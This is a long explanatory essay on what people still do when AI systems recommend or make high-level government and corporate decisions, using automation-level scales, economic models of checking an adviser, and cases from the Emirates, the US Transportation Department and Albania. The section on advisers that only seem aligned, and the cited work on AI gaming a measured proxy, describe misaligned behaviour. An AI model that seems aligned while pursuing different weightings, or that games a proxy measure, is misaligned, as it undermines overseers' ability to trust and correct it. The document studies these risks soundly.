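# What People Still Do When AI Makes the High-Level Decisions

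## Levels of automation and what it means to be in charge

A high-level decision is a choice of goals, policy, strategy or major resources that binds an organisation or a state, such as a national budget, a merger or a rule on who qualifies for asylum. Governments, companies and armed forces increasingly use AI systems to collect the evidence for such decisions, draft the options and recommend one, while a minister, a board or a commander keeps the right to decide. The residual human role is what people still do under that arrangement. It may include a real power to decide otherwise, or it may amount to rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without a check that could have led to its rejection.

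Most of what researchers know about people who oversee machines comes from cockpits, power stations and factories. Human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, has had terms since the 1970s for how work is divided between a person and a computer. Economists have separate terms for who is in charge of an organisation. The two sets of terms fit together fairly well, though neither was developed for a government cabinet assisted by AI.

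### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where the work was too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone. The two MIT engineers wanted something in between, so they listed the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. Each way is a level of automation, which describes how much of the task the machine does. Later authors usually cite a condensed version of the list.

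| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses, acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes it or looks for another |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a set delay | Can veto until the delay runs out |
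| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Gets whatever report comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention because it changes what happens when a person doesn't respond. A distracted or absent person holds up the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. The step from level 3 to level 4 is less obvious but also matters, because someone who was comparing several options now has a single proposal to judge.

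The scale is still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user), traces today's autonomy levels back to Sheridan and Verplank. It takes its five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names them after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. How to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" at the approver level is an unsolved design question.

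A single automation rating for a whole system doesn't show how much automation varies between its tasks. A radar installation, for example, can detect every aircraft in range automatically while an officer makes each decision about them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. This distinction is useful for governments because constitutions and company charters apply to the choosing stage, where somebody signs or votes. A computer can take over the gathering and analysis without anyone amending a statute.

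### The supervisor and the loop

Sheridan's other lasting concept is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained the term by analogy with a manager and human staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise the results for the manager. A minister with a civil service already fits that description. In a short essay, *Automation*, Sheridan also wrote that modelling a person's relation to automation is "not unlike modeling 'management'".

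The supervisor has five tasks:

- Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop, including the choice of subgoals.
- Instructing means programming those plans into it.
- Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small adjustments.
- Intervening means breaking in, to stop one task and start another or to deal with an emergency.
- Learning means drawing from experience whatever will improve the next round of planning.

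The tasks happen at different rates. Adjustments are constant, interventions occasionally lead to new instructions, and lessons inform the planning only at long intervals. Sheridan's essay lists six tasks because it adds diagnosing the problem before intervening. Neither list includes approving a finished plan.

Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on the world, senses the result and corrects itself, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In the broad sense, it may only condense data into a display or turn a general command into detailed steps. A system that briefs a minister but cannot spend money still falls under the broad sense. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of control is happening, because she sees and acts only through the computer.

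The "loop" in "human in the loop" is this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report sorted autonomous weapons by the operator's place in it. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. On the ten-level scale, these correspond roughly to level 5 and below, level 6, and level 7 and above. However, Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their operators could supervise them so little. It is similarly doubtful whether a person who approves everything is really in the loop.

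People can also stay in charge by writing the rules beforehand. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of permission for AI agents, nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Across the upper three, human control shifts from watching the agent work to setting its limits in advance. At the highest level, people define the policy and boundaries before operation begins, and the agent makes and carries out decisions with nobody supervising the steps. In Sheridan's terms, people still plan and instruct but no longer monitor or intervene. Low levels also carry a risk. At "instructions on", the agent only advises, but the paper notes that its advice can indirectly degrade human decisions.

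### Formal and real authority

None of these scales measures who is in charge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control of it. The board may be under the sway of the top executives, who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

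Aghion and Tirole trace the gap between formal and real authority to information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but will refrain if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things. They wrote about human subordinates, but their definitions work equally well when the better-informed party is a computer system. If a minister loses real authority after her ministry adopts such a system, that authority may have passed to the supplier, or to the official who configured the software, rather than to the system itself.

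### A ministry divides its budget

An invented health ministry divides 6 billion euros a year among 40 hospital regions. The table rates each stage of this work before and after the ministry adopts AI. The ten levels describe choosing, so the ratings for the other stages are rough.

| Stage | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering | Officials send out forms and visit some regions (level 1) | The system draws on hospital records and selects its own sources, flagging a few (level 9) |
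| Analysing | Economists forecast demand with spreadsheets (level 2) | The system forecasts demand and shows its workings to anyone who asks (level 8) |
| Choosing | Officials write three plans; the minister picks or mixes them (level 1) | The system proposes one plan; the minister approves or refuses (level 5) |
| Acting | Clerks prepare the payments; software makes them once a manager approves (level 5) | The minister's signature releases every payment, and a report follows (level 7) |

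The minister signs in both columns. Her legal powers have not changed, no money moves without her, and it is correct to say that there is a human in the loop. But her signature is now the only human act between the hospital records and the bank transfers. If the system compares 10,000 possible plans and puts forward one, she decides whether that plan goes ahead without seeing the other 9,999 or choosing among them.

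Even before AI, the minister did not have full control. Her officials had already narrowed her options to three plans, and the budget director may have held the real authority for years. But the old ministry had economists who had built the forecast and could tell her that the figure for the north was uncertain. She loses that source of objections unless somebody deliberately keeps it.

The ratings also give little information about how a particular minister behaves. At level 5, one minister might have two economists rebuild the forecast for five regions, find that the system has missed a hospital closure, and send the plan back, while her successor might sign his plan between two meetings. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, treats a decision like the successor's as automated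 in effect if he accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it says organisations should presume that the system is operating on its own and arrange their oversight accordingly.

A minister who signs quickly may still be in charge, however. Suppose a third minister spent the spring deciding that rural access should count double, had the system configured to match, and tested it on last year's figures. If she then signs in five minutes, her priorities still determine the result. She exercised her authority in planning and instructing, which an observer who timed only the signature would miss.

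### What the level scales leave out

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest criticism of level scales. It begins by noting that the title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which most users of the scale have forgotten. A budget consists of thousands of such steps, such as deciding whether an empty ward counts as spare capacity or how to treat a region that reported late. A plan at level 5 as a whole can therefore contain any number of small choices made at level 10. Johnson and colleagues also observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Similarly, a ministry can describe its budget process as fully human by defining the task as signing the budget.

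They also doubt that each higher level gives the machine more power. Whoever fetches the options may hold more power than the person choosing among them, if the fetcher can filter the options and the chooser has no other way to learn what exists. On this argument, a short list at level 3 may take more control away from a minister than a single recommendation at level 5 that comes with the full list. The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion because it covers both working without help and acting without orders. Calling the ministry's system "semi-autonomous" obscures the fact that it does the entire analysis unaided but spends nothing until told to.

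The main objection to level scales is that they assume a task can move from person to machine while the rest of the work stays the same. Critics call this the substitution myth. When the economists stop forecasting, the minister's Monday meeting changes too, because her questions used to come from their disagreements. The EDPS warns of a related error, the "MABA-MABA trap" (men are better at, machines are better at), which is the belief that the strengths of people and machines will add up if each does the work that suits it.

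The inventors of the scales knew most of this. Sheridan and Verplank expected that as computers took over some human functions, the remaining ones would become more demanding. Their original table had a column for the human's functions and arrows showing how the human and the computer depended on each other. The condensed list dropped both the column and the arrows. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Sheridan later said that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

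Levels-of-automation models may also fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions and observations diverge. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber on this point in an exchange with him. Johnson and colleagues see little value in the levels beyond labelling. Labels are useful for asking who does what in a ministry, but they are poor evidence of whether the person at the end of the process could have decided differently.

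### How a budget differs from a flight

Research on operating tasks, such as keeping an aircraft on course, has found two problems. People perform badly when they must take over a task they have only been watching. Lisanne Bainbridge analysed this out-of-the-loop problem in 1983. People also tend to follow a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves, which is called automation bias. High-level decisions differ from operating tasks in ways that could make these problems either less or more serious.

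High-level decisions are rare. A short-haul pilot may land several times a day, while a ministry divides its budget once a year and a government may meet one banking crisis in a generation. Much of the trouble in cockpits comes from staying alert for hours and then having seconds to act, whereas a minister can take a week and consult people. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, so having more time should help her keep control of the decision. But rare decisions are also harder to practise. An airline can put a crew through the same engine failure in a simulator until they get it right, while a ministry doesn't have hundreds of comparable budgets on which to train a minister or test a system.

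The most worrying difference is in feedback. A pilot who handles a stall badly finds out at once. If the ministry underfunds a region, the waiting lists may lengthen three years later, after a bad flu season and a change of government, and experts will disagree about the cause. Sheridan and Hennessy expected people's trust in a machine to become more accurate over time, provided the system gave them reasonable feedback. Without it, misplaced trust can last indefinitely. Even good evidence may not be enough. They cite a 1982 finding by Wood that relative novices sometimes handed a task to a computer even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. The cockpit findings come from settings with fast and clear feedback, so they are probably too optimistic here. Unlike a crash, though, slow harm often leaves time for repair, because next year's budget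 can correct this year's.

The comparison with pilots is more mixed when it comes to goals. Everyone aboard an aircraft wants it to land safely, but no fact settles whether the ministry should favour the oldest population or the longest waiting list. The minister can therefore reject a plan because she gives more weight to rural access, without having to forecast better than the machine. Pilots rarely have such a reason to refuse, and to that extent the cockpit results are too pessimistic a guide to her position. But any system that ranks budgets contains some weighting, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately, and no alarm will alert her to one she would have rejected. Sheridan foresaw this difficulty in his own profession. Human factors specialists were used to being given their performance criteria or finding them obvious, and he expected that they would now have to infer them on the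 spot.

Finally, many people take part in high-level decisions. A cockpit usually has a crew of two, while a budget passes through a cabinet, a parliament and an audit office, and some of those people have a strong motive to find fault with it. An opposition politician whose constituency stands to lose may catch the kind of error that a tired crew might miss. But Aghion and Tirole argue that a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors share the benefit of intervening, since each has less reason to take the trouble, and gains more if they can intervene only unanimously. Extra reviewers also help less when they all rely on the same information. If the cabinet, the auditors and the opposition all work from the ministry's forecast, they are likely to miss whatever it left out.

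## What governments and companies have handed to AI so far

In the invented health ministry, one signature was the only human step between the hospital records and the bank transfers. The real governments that have announced the most in this area have not gone that far. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal services to AI agents. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister. In all three cases, officials claimed a larger role for AI in choosing than anyone has since documented. Much less is public about its role in gathering and analysing information, where it may already matter more.

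### Half of the Emirates' federal services

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirates' prime minister, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would be level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. But he also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which would be level 4 or below. He did not explain in which services AI would make the decisions and in which it would only support them.

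The meaning of "half" is also unclear, because the government has not defined when a service counts as moved. Suppose a government has 400 services, and 200 of them are renewals of licences and permits under fixed rules. It could hand over all 200 and reach its target without changing who makes policy. If the 200 included deciding which industries get subsidies, AI would be making some policy decisions at the same 50%.

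In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The announcement lists four categories (services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but not the services themselves, so an outsider can't tell whether an agent will print a trade licence or decide who gets one. The government will also train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. A national retreat will then develop the full strategy, so the government set its target before it had a plan for meeting it. These steps are all preparation, and neither text describes a decision that an agent had already taken.

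On the available evidence, the programme mostly covers operating tasks, and the Cabinet still makes and signs the policy decisions. Ministers made several at the same two Cabinet meetings. In April they approved 16 international agreements and reconstituted the board of a state development bank. In May they adopted a national policy on digital healthcare and ordered the drafting of a law on AI in medicine. All of these are recorded in the official texts as Cabinet decisions. There is no public information on whether AI tools prepared any of the papers.

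The programme could still weaken the people in charge, because for two years the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the new systems. A minister who holds back a service because the agent decides badly will look slow. Each minister also heads the team that moves the ministry's services to AI and sets the indicators for judging the result. The government promises to assess performance and impact continuously before any wider rollout. That could reward caution if the assessor is independent, but the government has not said who the assessor will be.

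### Drafting regulations with Gemini

A US federal regulation is a high-level decision because it can bind a whole industry for decades. The Department of Transportation's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, and writing one can take months or years. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to use its own version of Gemini for much of the drafting.

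More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, with staff doing the rest. The presenter also expected staff to catch errors. An employee came away thinking that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

Gemini's demonstration that day supports a smaller claim. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords and got a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a planned rule. According to one staff member, the document seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part. Gemini had apparently written only the explanation of the rule. That explanation could easily fill 80% of a notice's pages, but writing it could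 involve almost none of the decisions. If the rule is about how often airlines must inspect a part, somebody still has to choose between 500 flight hours and 1,000.

A current model could easily supply the missing text, but that would leave people with a smaller role. Unless an official had told the model whether to use 500 or 1,000, it would propose one itself, and a proofreader looks for wrong citations and garbled sentences, not for a poorly chosen number. On the ten-level scale, staff would go from finding the options to approving one.

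The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. He estimated that Gemini could produce a draft in 20 minutes. His other remarks suggest that he did not intend to spend the rest of the month having people test and rewrite it. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and spoke of "flooding the zone". By then, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees.

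Specialists disagreed about whether the idea was sound. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared it to letting a high school intern write the rules, which undersells current models. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, with a lot of scepticism, but doubted that producing many words amounts to a good government decision. Better models don't remove this objection, because federal rules must rest on reasoned decision-making, and a persuasive explanation written after the fact is not evidence that anyone reasoned that way beforehand.

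ProPublica found one case in which the Department of Transportation had used AI to draft a rule, according to a staff member briefed on the matter. It was a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished. The rule's subject, how much of it Gemini wrote and what staff changed are not public. The department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort is doubtful. Four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and one of them called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

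Albania has also tried using AI to help draft law. It wants to join the European Union by 2030 and must first write thousands of pages of EU legislation into its own law. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) describes a 2.6 million euro tender in 2023 for AI to help with this, and a deal Prime Minister Edi Rama made with Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, to use ChatGPT. The EU has already made most of the policy choices in this legislation, so a drafting system has fewer left to make by accident.

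### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's website. That September, Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025) reported his promise that it would manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts. Taken literally, his promise would give Diella all four stages, from reading the bids to awarding the contract, for a large part of state spending.

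The president's decrees did not list Diella, Albania's "virtual minister", among the 16 members of the cabinet, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). They made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running it. The government said repeatedly that Diella would work under human supervision and that elected officials would still make the decisions, according to EUISS. The avatar declared, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," in a video that Rama's government played in parliament three days after the cabinet's appointment.

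There is no good evidence that Diella has decided a tender. In October 2025 DW found no sign that it had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist DW interviewed called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026 IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still said that Diella would eventually help evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how. More recent accounts suggest some involvement. In November 2026 VloraNews' *Rama zgjeron "ekipin" virtual/ Pas Diellës, së shpejti shfaqet edhe Gjoni* described Diella as included in public procurement, but did not identify a contract it had awarded. Officials most likely still award every contract, perhaps with some help from Diella in processing the data.

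Outsiders can't check this, because the government has kept the important details to itself. About six months into Diella's term, Anliker wrote in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that it was unclear what data the system uses, who programs and supervises it, and what criteria it would use to judge bids. The code is not public either. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but an auditor would need all of this information.

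The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which reports to Rama, built Diella with Microsoft. In December 2025 prosecutors put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that more than 40 million euros in assets had been ordered seized. It added that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case was still open in October 2026, when Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported that the High Court had replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report to the police and a ban on leaving the country.

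These allegations are unproven and do not involve Diella, but they expose a weakness in Rama's argument that a chatbot has no cousins to favour. Somebody still has to decide how much the price of a bid counts against the bidder's experience. If experience counts for 60% of the score, an established supplier can beat a cheaper newcomer every time without anyone bribing an official over a particular contract. An honest agency could choose that weighting for good reasons, so the tenders would look clean even if a corrupt agency had chosen it.

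Meanwhile, 39 deputies of the opposition Democratic Party had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and had given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the court's statement, which acknowledges that the court had never dealt with AI before. The judges set out a general principle first: using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. They then considered three grounds on which they might have reviewed the decrees, and found that none applied:

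- The court can review general rules, but these clauses affect only one person, the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.
- It can examine whether a person may hold a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court describing the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The court regards Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

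The ruling is a weak endorsement of the arrangement because it rests largely on what the court may review. It is much clearer that Diella has no formal authority, whatever its title, and that an official who signs an award Diella recommended has made the award. The court had no reason to consider real authority, which could shift to Diella without any change in the law if procurement officers came to approve every ranking it produced.

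Rama has carried on. News of a second procurement assistant, named Gjoni, came on 17 November, according to Kokonozi's (2026) report for the public broadcaster, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The same day, Diella's avatar acted as a spokesperson, presenting a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The plan Rama announced in October 2025, for 83 more chatbots to assist members of parliament, might turn out to matter more. These assistants would attend meetings, take notes and give advice. They would have no vote, but a busy member might know a debate only from their notes.

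### AI in the boardroom

Some companies have given software a role on their boards. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm named VITAL had joined its board. VITAL analysed biotech companies as possible investments, and in practice it was closer to an observer than a director. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced a system named Aiden Insight as a board observer without a vote. In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced a voting seat for a system named SKAI.

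An AI with one vote on a board seldom decides the outcome. On a board of nine where five votes carry a motion, the AI's vote changes the result only if the eight human directors split four to four. Its analysis could have far more influence, because all eight may read it before they vote. Boards rarely publish their minutes, so outsiders can't calculate an override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that the directors changed or rejected. Researchers have begun to compare AI boards with human ones in simulations, but these can't show what happens at Samruk-Kazyna.

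The best guide to how common any of this is comes from a survey of executives, not directors. Most figures on AI in the boardroom come from companies that sell software to boards and often survey their own customers. *Firm Data on AI*, published in early 2026 by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, avoided that problem by drawing stratified samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the almost 6,000 senior executives surveyed, more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was about an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all.

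An hour and a half is 3% of a 50-hour week. Use has probably grown since then, because the models have improved so much. Hours are also a poor measure of influence. An executive who spends ten minutes asking a chatbot whether to close a factory, and follows the answer, has given it more influence than a colleague who spends two hours a week using it to tidy up emails.

### How much of the choosing has moved

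| Case | What officials or the company announced | What AI does, on the evidence | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emirates | Agents decide and act in half of services and operations | Undisclosed for each service; no policy decision on record | The Cabinet, for policy |
| US Transportation Department | Gemini does 80–90% of the work of writing rules | Analysing and proposing, in one unpublished draft | Agency officials, after White House review |
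| Albania | Diella awards all public tenders | Answers citizens' questions; perhaps processes procurement data | Procurement officials; Rama answers for the system |
| Company boards | Observer seats and one vote | Analysing, and in one case voting | The directors |

None of these cases includes a documented high-level decision that AI took from evidence to execution. The Emirates' programme may come close for individual services, and armed forces have had officers approve machine-generated targets at speed, but both are closer to operating tasks than to choosing a policy or a war aim. Near-complete automation of decisions that bind a state or a company has so far only been announced. The models' abilities are probably not the obstacle, since systems that can do a day's skilled work unaided could certainly rank bids or draft a rule. Governments have so far been unwilling, or legally unable,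 to let the results take effect without a person's signature.

The human role in Albania is larger than advertised, because the prime minister answers for a system that supposedly replaced human discretion. It was also larger than advertised in the Transportation Department's demonstration, where a person picked the topic and people would still have had to write the binding text.

Officials have less control than they claim when they offer a signature as proof of it. EUISS argues that Diella, by sorting and framing information, takes countless "micro-decisions" that no politician sees. Suppose a tender attracts 30 bids and the rules call for 20 scores on each. The official who signs the award relies on a ranking built from 600 judgements, and she may have made none of them. The same could happen with a regulation if staff only proofread the AI's draft.

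The cases above are a biased sample, because somebody wanted each of them known. A civil servant can ask a chatbot for three options on housing policy and put them in the minister's briefing without any announcement, decree or court review. The minister chooses freely among the three but may not know that a chatbot picked them. If officials use AI about as much as the surveyed executives do, this happens in many offices for a small part of each week. This practice has probably already affected more high-level decisions than Diella has.

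## Why a superior with a capable adviser stops checking

A minister who approves an AI system's plan without checking it may be acting sensibly. Checking takes time and is worthwhile only when it turns up a better plan. The better her adviser, the less often that happens. Economists modeled this trade-off in the 1990s. The main complication with an AI adviser is that its aims may be harder to verify than a colleague's.

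### The arithmetic of checking

Aghion and Tirole built their distinction between formal and real authority into a small mathematical model. A superior can choose one project or none, and an adviser looks into the projects for her. At the start neither knows what any project is worth. In the simplest version only two are worth considering. One gives the superior a benefit B and the other gives her nothing, and one of the two is the adviser's favourite. Some of the rest would do real harm, so nobody picks blindly. The model then runs as follows:

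1. The superior decides how hard to investigate. With probability E she learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. Aghion and Tirole allow any cost that climbs ever more steeply with E, and E²/2 is a simple example.
2. The adviser learns the same facts with probability e, and then proposes its own favourite.
3. That favourite is also the superior's favourite with probability α, which measures how well their aims agree.
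4. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite whatever the adviser proposes. If she is not, she approves the proposal, because it may suit her and at worst brings her nothing.

With B set to 1, her expected payoff is E + (1 − E)αe − E²/2. Being informed is worth 1 to her and relying on the adviser is worth αe, so a little more investigation adds 1 − αe to her payoff per unit of E and subtracts E through the E²/2 term. She stops where the two are equal, at E = 1 − αe.

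With a mediocre adviser, for whom α and e are both 0.5, the superior informs herself with probability 0.75. If both values rise to 0.95, that probability falls to about 0.10. Her payoff rises from 0.53 to 0.91, so she has good reason to welcome the better adviser. But the chance that a proposal goes through unchecked, (1 − E)e, rises from 12.5% to 86%, so the adviser gains most of the real authority even though the superior's formal authority is unchanged.

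Higher stakes, by contrast, lead the superior to check more. If B doubles, so does E, which is somewhat reassuring when the decision is a national budget. A heavier workload leads her to check each decision less. If she has ten equally important files and the same total capacity for work, she does a tenth as much checking on each, so even with the mediocre adviser she informs herself about each file with probability 0.075. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a firm, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect to get their way. Software doesn't need this encouragement, so a ministry that leaves its AI system unsupervised gives up control without gaining initiative.

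### An adviser that only seems aligned

The superior in these examples knows α. Suppose instead that she believes α is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, and that she correctly believes e is 0.95. She then checks as little as she would with the excellent adviser.

| Adviser | E | Chance she approves a plan that doesn't suit her | Her expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 0.75 | 6% | 0.53 |
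| α = 0.95, e = 0.95 | 0.10 | 4% | 0.91 |
| α = 0.6, e = 0.95, and she knows it | 0.43 | 22% | 0.66 |
| α = 0.6, e = 0.95, but she believes α = 0.95 | 0.10 | 34% | 0.61 |

Her mistake lowers her result by only about 0.055, from 0.66 to 0.61. She expected 0.91, but most of the shortfall comes from having a worse adviser than she thought, so better decisions about when to check would recover only a small part of it.

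The loss is small partly because the basic model assumes that an unsuitable project brings her nothing, when it could do damage. If approving an unsuitable plan instead gave her a payoff of −1, as a badly chosen hospital closure might, she would trust the adviser, set E at about 0.15 and get 0.30. Had she known the truth, she would have set E at 0.81 and got 0.52. Her loss from the mistake is now four times as large. The danger of misplaced trust therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst plausible proposal is.

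A more capable adviser can make the superior more likely to approve an unsuitable plan, even when she isn't fooled. If α stays at 0.6 and she knows it, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 leads her to cut her checking from 0.70 to 0.43, and her chance of approving an unsuitable plan rises from 6% to 22%. She is still better off on average because she also gets many more good plans.

A minister can judge an AI system's ability by whether its forecasts come true, but it is much harder for her to see whether the system weighs rural access against waiting lists as she would. Fluent, well-argued papers are poor evidence that it does. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) notes that AI outputs can signal competence and trustworthiness without being accurate. Good results may mislead her too, and neither problem requires the system to deceive anyone on purpose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*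 (2026) describes how an AI system that outgrows human oversight can improve a measured result while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. If she judges the health system by average waiting times, a plan that shortens them by neglecting patients who never join a list will look aligned with her priorities.

If the superior starts investigating only after a proposal arrives, as a minister handed a finished plan does, her best E is 1 − α. How much she checks then depends only on how far she believes the adviser shares her aims, not on how able the adviser is.

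### Advice that ends the search

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior always checks a little unless the adviser is perfect. In the theory of rational inattention, she may stop altogether. The theory assumes that people cannot take in all the available information, so they choose what to attend to by weighing the benefit against the mental effort. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant who is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than the alternative. In their illustration, an employer who is already about 90% sure that the applicant is better hires without reading anything. An AI recommendation can supply that confidence. Misplaced confidence does extra damage because it also affects which information she looks at.

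Advice can lower the quality of decisions even when it is entirely correct. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding which patients to treat. The 10% who are severely ill would gain 3 from treatment, another 30% would gain 1, and the remaining 60% would lose 3. Without AI, she orders tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient before the cost of testing. She then gets a system that identifies the severely ill without error. She treats those patients and stops testing the others, because treatment would harm two in three of them and leaving them untreated is a safe default. Her decisions are now worth 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less, because the patients who would gain 1 go untreated.

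The doctor's net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because she no longer does the testing that used to reduce it by 0.244 per patient. Similarly, if a system reliably flagged the three regions in crisis, a minister setting a budget might stop asking about the other 37.

The result has limits. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality when there are only two possibilities, such as whether or not a bank is solvent. But policy questions usually have more than two possible answers, so a minister's problem seems closer to the doctor's than to the bank example. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) summarises an earlier rational-inattention model in which AI assistance can make people think harder, so advice does not always reduce effort.

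### A chief executive with a private adviser

A superior can also lose sight of a decision because her subordinate has an AI adviser. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper they revised in August 2026, model a chief executive whose board both advises her and can dismiss her. They assume the following:

- The chief executive works to find a possible deal and then tries to judge it. Nobody knows her ability in advance, and without AI she judges half of all deals correctly.
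- She can find out that her judgement was wrong, but then has time to ask only one other source.
- Asking the board gives a good result with probability h, after allowing for the other work that directors neglect to help her. Asking the AI gives one with probability k, which is lower than h, and nobody learns that she asked.
- Going to the board reveals that she couldn't judge the deal. A tough board then replaces her, while a friendly one keeps her.
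- Shareholders choose her bonus and the probability that the board will be tough, which Ferreira and Li call monitoring intensity. They cannot simply buy her honesty with a large severance payment, because severance pay is capped.

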